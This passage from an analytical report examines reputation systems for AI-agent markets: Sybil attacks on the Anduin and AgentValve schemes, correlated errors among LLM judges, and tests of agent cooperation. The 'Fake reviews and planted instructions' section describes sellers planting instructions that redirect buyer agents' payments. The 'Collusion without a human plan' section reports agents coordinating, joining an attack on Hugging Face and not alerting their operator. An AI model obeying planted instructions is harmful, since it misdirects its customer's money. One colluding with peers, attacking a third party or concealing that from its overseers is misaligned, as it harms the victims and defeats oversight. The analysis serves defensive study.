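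An attack may also cost less than it appears to. Ramji and colleagues treat the attacker's payments to honest providers as lost, but the attacker receives the data or computing it paid for and may be able to use or resell it. And because Anduin rates each provider separately, the attacker can use the same payments to promote any number of providers. Its Sybils must also pay each provider they promote, but the attacker gets that money back. For $8,259 plus fees, it could fill the first ten places on every list, or keep replacements ready for when buyers discover that the first provider is a fraud.

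### Customers who regret paying

The theorem assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider. Ramji and colleagues reason that such a payment would reflect genuine service. The theorem therefore does not cover a provider that serves its customers well for months and then cheats, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. Honest customers' payments raise such a provider's rating without the attacker spending anything.

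They continue to do so after the fraud. Anduin has no way to register complaints, so a payment from a cheated customer counts as much as one from a satisfied customer. Regular payments over several weeks are reasonable evidence of satisfaction. But in 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data, the buyer had paid only once, and some of those buyers may have left because the service was bad.

The other important assumption is that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. Suppose A has spent $1 with a data service that the attacker secretly runs. A hundred Sybils each pay $1 to this service and $1 to the provider the attacker wants to promote, and all the money returns to the attacker. At the paper's average fee of 1.7 cents per payment, the 200 payments cost $3.40. The promoted provider then scores 100 under the sum and amplified ratings. The flow rating would give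 it only 1, because A's $1 link to the data service limits the flow, but buyers would have to accept the least accurate of Anduin's three ratings.

The researchers work for Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that buyers mostly use on x402. Circle would gain if agents could rely on payment records instead of deposits or identity checks. The researchers nonetheless openly report the weak result for the largest buyer.

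### AgentValve: reserving trust for each payment

Anduin only ranks providers, so a buyer can still send any amount to whichever one ranks first. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, controls whether a payment can go ahead. It adapts Bazaar's holds to a blockchain, where no company runs the market.

Suppose A wants to pay D $5. A trusts B up to $20, and B trusts D up to $12. A's software finds this route and submits it to a smart contract. The contract checks that both links have at least $5 available, reserves that amount on each, and sends the money to D. What happens next depends on A's feedback:

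| | A's trust in B | B's trust in D | A's trust in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $20 | $12 | $0 |
| While the job is open | $15 available, $5 reserved | $7 available, $5 reserved | $0 |
| After good feedback | $20 | $12 | $5 |
| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $20 | $12 | $0 |
| After bad feedback | $15 | $7 | $0 |

While A's job is open, other payments that rely on B's trust in D can total at most $7.

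AgentValve resembles credit networks such as Ripple, a payment system that transferred money using credit limits between its users. But nobody on an AgentValve route promises to pay another party's debts. If D cheats, A loses $5, while B loses only $5 of A's trust. B therefore has less reason to be careful than a guarantor who would have to refund A.

B may not even have meant to recommend D. Links between ordinary agents grow when a buyer leaves good feedback after a purchase, and AgentValve then uses those links to carry other buyers' payments. So a good supplier can become a link to every seller it was once satisfied with, whether or not it is a good judge of sellers.

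### What the bound covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, the total that honest agents can lose in open and further payments is capped at the combined capacity of their links to the attacker's agents. If those links add up to $500, honest agents can lose at most $500 to all the attacker's identities together.

They tested this with up to 10,000 Sybils, on a graph built from real Ethereum transfers and on artificial graphs. Under two simple global scores, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of Sybils. Under AgentValve, it never exceeded the cut, as had to happen because the test held the cut fixed while adding Sybils behind it. The result is good evidence that the software follows the theorem, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to win honest agents' trust.

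Zhang and colleagues warn that the bound covers risk at one moment, not total losses over time. Good feedback adds capacity, so a seller that completes $500 of honest work for A can gain $500 of A's trust to abuse. Bazaar permits the same profitable deception. Also, if D delivers software with a hidden backdoor and A notices only after the deadline, the contract has already released the reservation, and D can use the same capacity to cheat again. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

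### Buyers who destroy trust

Bad feedback reduces capacity, so a malicious buyer can use it to harm honest agents. The buyer sends a payment along a chain of them, receives good work, and complains anyway. The contract can't distinguish a dishonest buyer from a dishonest seller, so it reduces the capacity of every link on the route either way.

AgentValve limits this attack because an honest agent's software can carry a malicious buyer's payment only over a link that the buyer created by paying honest sellers and leaving good feedback. A false complaint uses up that link along with the others on the route. If routes can have at most *H* links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, or $9 with a limit of ten links.

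Zhang and colleagues reached this maximum on an artificial graph built for the purpose. On the Ethereum graph, the average loss was at most $3.60 for each dollar paid, because some link further along the route usually had too little capacity to lose more. As with Anduin, the attacker gets something in return for its payment, so its real cost may be much lower than the amount it paid.

The damage also depends on which links the attacker chooses. In the Ethereum graph, which had 1,628 links, removing the most important one left 12% of the previously connected pairs without a route, and removing the top five left 30% without one. A patient attacker could therefore do a lot of harm with a few complaints against the most important links. It could also do some harm without complaining, by repeatedly reserving capacity on a busy route and letting the deadline pass.

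### Honest trade that can't get through

The Ethereum graph shows how little trust there currently is to work with. It links 1,055 owners of AI agents registered under ERC-8004 by their payments to each other from January to August 2026. Zhang and colleagues left out the registry's ratings because they considered them unreliable, and treated every payment as if it had earned good feedback. Even so, a chain of links led from one owner to another in only 2% of cases.

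They then tried 100 payments between connected owners, none larger than about $12. In 44 cases, no combination of routes could have carried the payment. With generous limits on the length and number of routes, 50 payments went through. In an artificial market of 8,192 agents with six links each, all 100 went through. The real graph averaged about one and a half links per owner, so AgentValve would suit a much denser market than the one that exists.

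The fees are also high for small purchases. When a buyer already trusts the seller directly, admitting a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 at the Ethereum prices in the paper, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. If the trust runs through a single route of four links, the fee is $0.07 to $0.36. Leaving good feedback adds $0.015 to $0.075. A cheaper blockchain would reduce these fees, but for now the protection can cost more than the average purchase, which is nine cents.

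### Buying a way in

Under a flow-based score, someone with no links has no standing. Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can't rate a new provider until a customer of one of the buyer's known providers has used that new provider. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, but those buyers then have to rely on whoever approved the list.

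AgentValve starts from a set of trust seeds called TrustRoots, which its proofs assume are honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and automatically receives the same amount of trust from a TrustRoot, as long as the TrustRoot has budget left. Nobody checks the seller's work first. A fee of 90 cents would let a newcomer have about ten average jobs open at once.

The fee makes simple fraud unprofitable. A seller that pays $1,000 for $1,000 of trust, then steals $1,000 and gets caught, only breaks even. But if its victims don't notice before the deadline, it keeps the trust and can steal again without paying another fee.

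The fee also makes a seller's initial standing depend on its money rather than the quality of its work. A careful translator with $5 can take on $5 of work at a time, while a careless competitor with $5,000 can take on $5,000 of work. The translator can catch up by earning good feedback, but the competitor may have used up the TrustRoot's budget by then.

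## Language-model agents as raters and as readers of ratings

AgentValve adds trust after good feedback, so it depends on buyers who can tell good work from bad. In a market for AI agents, many of those buyers will run on large language models (LLMs). These buyers will rate the agents they hire and read reviews and sellers' descriptions to choose whom to hire next.

### Why a hundred raters can count as two

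An average rating becomes more reliable with more raters if they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But raters that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* raters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If a single rating has an error variance of *v*, the average of all *n* has a variance of

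*v* (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent ratings has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.5, 100 raters count as 1.98 and 1,000 raters count as 1.998. The effective number of raters can never exceed 1/*r*, which is two in this case. When *r* is 1, any number of raters counts as one, so a hundred honest companies whose agents all made identical errors would add no more information than a hundred Sybils run by one owner.

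Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *r* by asking AI judges which of two answers was better and comparing their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each. Over 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were as correlated between judges with different instructions as between judges with the same instructions.

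They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs, including some of the strongest models available:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
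| All six strong models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet their errors were the most correlated. If three judges were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The majority verdict of these three was right 93.3% of the time, so the second and third votes added very little. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same models averaged 71%, and their majority verdict was right only 68% of the time.

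Adding the five small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges and slightly improved the majority's accuracy, but the three best models on their own were more accurate. The formula measures how much averaging reduces error, so a panel of poor but independent judges can have a high effective number.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs' errors correlate with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper could not determine how much of this overlap came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

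These experiments probably overstate the problem for ratings of agents, because every judge saw the same answers. If B and C hire D for different translations, they can't both misread the same sentence. But if their models share a weakness in legal vocabulary, both will overlook D's legal mistakes, and adding more raters with that weakness won't reveal them.

A market could group raters by model and limit each group's influence, much as Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping them by funder. But the market usually can't verify which model a rater uses, so an attacker could claim a different one for each Sybil. Grouping by the company that made the model would also miss much of the overlap. On the 400 pairs, strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

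### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect which agents get good ratings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each company or model family to grade other models' answers. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. A judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given the same answer.

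*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores a judge model gave other models and those models' similarity to the judge. A significant relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, though part of the correlation could arise because better models tend to resemble each other.

This can put a worse agent ahead of a better one even when nobody cheats. Suppose D gets 20% of its translations wrong and E, which runs on a different model, gets 12% wrong. The raters run on D's model. They notice 90% of E's mistakes but only 40% of D's, because they would have made many of D's mistakes themselves. They therefore record failures in 10.8% of E's translations and 8% of D's, and D ranks higher.

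If most buyers use one popular model, agents built on that model will have an advantage in the ratings, which may persuade more operators to adopt it. Comparing the raters' scores will not reveal the error, because the raters agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each combination of judge and judged model against known correct answers. A market could do this by occasionally giving agents jobs with known correct results, but somebody would have to prepare those jobs and keep them secret.

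### Fake reviews and planted instructions

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily sellers can mislead AI buyers in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned them, received offers and paid. The market was run at two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

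In the manipulation tests, a business added one of these to its description:

- fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- invented reviews and claims of popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings that competitors might cause food poisoning
- planted instructions telling the customer's agent to choose this business, in a mild version and a more alarming one

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did too, although the more alarming planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models were also especially susceptible to fake credentials and reviews. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, rarely paid the dishonest business, but only because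 it rarely completed a payment to any business.

The results show that a capable model can ignore crude boasting, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles fake ratings. The market had no rating system, so the invented reviews appeared in the seller's own advertisement, where a careful buyer should doubt them. Fake reviews on Amazon were more convincing because they came from separate accounts with real purchases.

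The tests also used fixed texts. A real attacker could try thousands of versions against a copy of the buyer's model and keep the one that works best. If many buyers use that model, the same text may work on all of them. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate, but attackers can use newer models too.

Planted instructions could also appear in a review. An ERC-8004 feedback record can link to a file with details, and an agent that opens the file reads whatever the reviewer wrote. A buyer can avoid this risk by having an ordinary program calculate the score and giving the language model only the number. The model would then not see the explanation, which might be the most useful part of an honest review.

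A good score may not matter if the buyer never compares sellers. In Bansal and colleagues' market, agents picked the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker could exploit both weaknesses by listing many Sybils that answer instantly.

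### Does reputation make agents cooperate?

Ratings are also supposed to improve conduct, because an agent that cheats may lose future business. Several experiments have tested whether language models respond to this incentive.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a donation game. In each round, the players pair up, and one player in each pair (the donor) can give up an amount *c* so that the other (the recipient) gains a larger amount *b*. The players then swap roles and find new partners. No two players meet twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. In the version with gossip, the recipient tells everyone how the donor behaved.

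A selfish player who refuses to give saves *c* now. If the others hear about it and refuse to help in return, the player loses *b* in the next round. Let γ be the value of a dollar next round compared with a dollar today. Giving then pays if γ*b* is at least *c*, or

γ ≥ *c*/*b*

If a gift costs $1 and is worth $3 to the recipient, players have a reason to give as long as they value a dollar next round at 33 cents or more today. But if everyone else refuses to give regardless of the gossip, refusing is still the best response, so gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

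Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, which they told to pursue their own interests. Without gossip, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never gave anything, and the four chat models gave 0% to 36% of the time. With gossip, all eight gave 60% to 100% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode rose from 0% to 100%.

The reasoning models mostly stopped cooperating when the players knew which round would be the last. A selfish player has no reason to give in the final round, so a refusal in the round before it can't be punished, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Some chat models kept giving. An operator that plans to close or sell an agent also knows when the last round will be, even if the agent's customers don't.

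The researchers then added two colluding agents that never gave anything, and that praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still did better than the colluders. This is encouraging, but an attack by two agents is very small. The players also could not change their names or create Sybils, and every message reached everyone.

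Replacing the written gossip with a 1 or a 0 reduced cooperation sharply when the players had not agreed on what the numbers meant. Even when they had agreed, several models did worse with the numbers than with written messages. This suggests that the ERC-8004 registries lose useful information because reviewers can post numbers without a common scale.

In Ren, Fu and colleagues' *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents also kept reputations for one another and could cut off partners they distrusted. Cooperation collapsed without the reputation system and survived with it in all three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a test of voluntary contributions and an investment game. Zhu and colleagues point out that this experiment included altruistic agents from the start, which weakens the evidence.

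Ren and colleagues also found that their agents preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism. eBay's records also contained few complaints, but mainly because users feared retaliation. In Zhu and colleagues' game, reasoning models usually criticised players who refused to give, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. The number of warnings in an agent market may therefore depend on which models the raters use.

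*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways to encourage cooperation. It tested six models in four games with two or three players. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. All six models cheated when they played once with nothing added to encourage cooperation.

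Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan everyone can see in advance. Under a contract, the players agree to change the payoffs, for example by making anyone who cheats pay the other player 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a partner who cooperates, it yields 2, while cheating yields 3 − 2 = 1. Against a partner who cheats, it yields 0 + 2 = 2, while cheating yields 1 because the two payments cancel out.

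Repeated play also encouraged cooperation when partners stayed the same, but much less when they changed. Markets of strangers need reputation because partners change. But if B fairly refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, a record that shows only the refusal makes B look like a cheat too. Observers also need to know who B's partner was and how that partner had behaved before, which requires a longer record and more careful reading.

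The contract result fits the earlier argument for making agents or their guarantors pay for failures. But in these games a program can identify exactly who cheated, which isn't possible in most real markets.

### Collusion without a human plan

People can instruct agents to collude, but agents may also start to coordinate on their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated with each other during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that none of the agents alerted OpenAI and that one cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

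The incident shows that a large group of agents can coordinate against the wishes of the company running them. It also weakens the assumption that agents will report each other's misconduct. The 1,200 witnesses stayed silent, and a reputation system that treated the absence of complaints as evidence of good behaviour would have wrongly counted that silence in the agents' favour.

The episode does not show that agents in a market would inflate each other's ratings. These agents belonged to one company and were working on the same very difficult test, whereas agents in a market have different owners and often compete. The investigation also covered only a small part of the episode. If agents in a market did begin to trade favourable ratings, the usual checks for shared funding or ownership would not detect this, because each agent would have a real, separate owner.

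### Reputation among other grounds for trust

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six reasons one agent might have to trust another:

| Ground for trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An agent's description of its own skills | Nobody has checked it |
| Brief | A credential signed by a third party | The issuer may be careless, or the credential out of date |
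| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that a certain program ran | Many tasks are hard to specify and check |
| Stake | A deposit the agent loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misbehaviour, and cheating may bring in more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings from past customers | Attackers can fake ratings, and honest ones arrive after the damage |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can access or spend | The limits also restrict honest agents, and some agents may escape them |

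Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trusting an agent is enough. They would use reputation to rank agents, set limits on how often an agent can act, and decide whose work to check more closely. But they argue that for consequential actions, a good reputation should never replace proofs, deposits or limits on access. One of their reasons, specific to language models, is that an agent with an excellent record can still read a planted instruction during its next job and act against its customer. A spending limit still works, whatever caused the bad behaviour.

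Hu and Rong base their comparison on known weaknesses and include no experiments. Their advice about reputation fits well with the evidence from eBay, XZ Utils and the ERC-8004 registries. Their confidence in proofs is harder to apply to work such as translation, because cryptography can't prove that a translation is good. They also rely heavily on ERC-8004's validation registry, but six months later Xiong and colleagues did not find it operating on any of the main networks they studied.

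### When the model changes but the record stays

Ratings stay with an agent's name when its operator replaces the model or rewrites the instructions. Even a single sentence added to the instructions could make a purchasing agent favour one supplier without making its answers look any different.

Suppose D's customers were satisfied with 98% of its jobs, but there is a 20% chance that its operator has since switched to a cheaper model that satisfies them only 60% of the time. The chance that the next job goes well is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%. Ten thousand more ratings from before the possible switch would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not reduce the 20% chance of a switch.

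Hu and Rong propose reassessing an agent whenever its model or owner changes, and treating a major update as the start of a probationary period. This would burden honest operators every time they improved their agents. If the reassessment cleared the whole record, a dishonest operator could also announce an update to get rid of bad ratings. A safer rule would keep the bad ratings and discount the good ones until the new version had proved trustworthy.

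Any such rule needs a way to detect the change. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes cryptographically tying an agent's code to its identity and to the user responsible for it, which would reveal a change in the code. But many agents use a model on another company's server, and their code stays the same when that company replaces the model. If the model is popular, thousands of agents could change on the same day, and all their records would become less reliable.

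The record would still contain some evidence about the operator, who chose the old model, when to update it, and whether to compensate customers when it failed. That evidence can remain useful after a model is replaced, but only if buyers know who the operator is and the operator can't sell the name to someone else.
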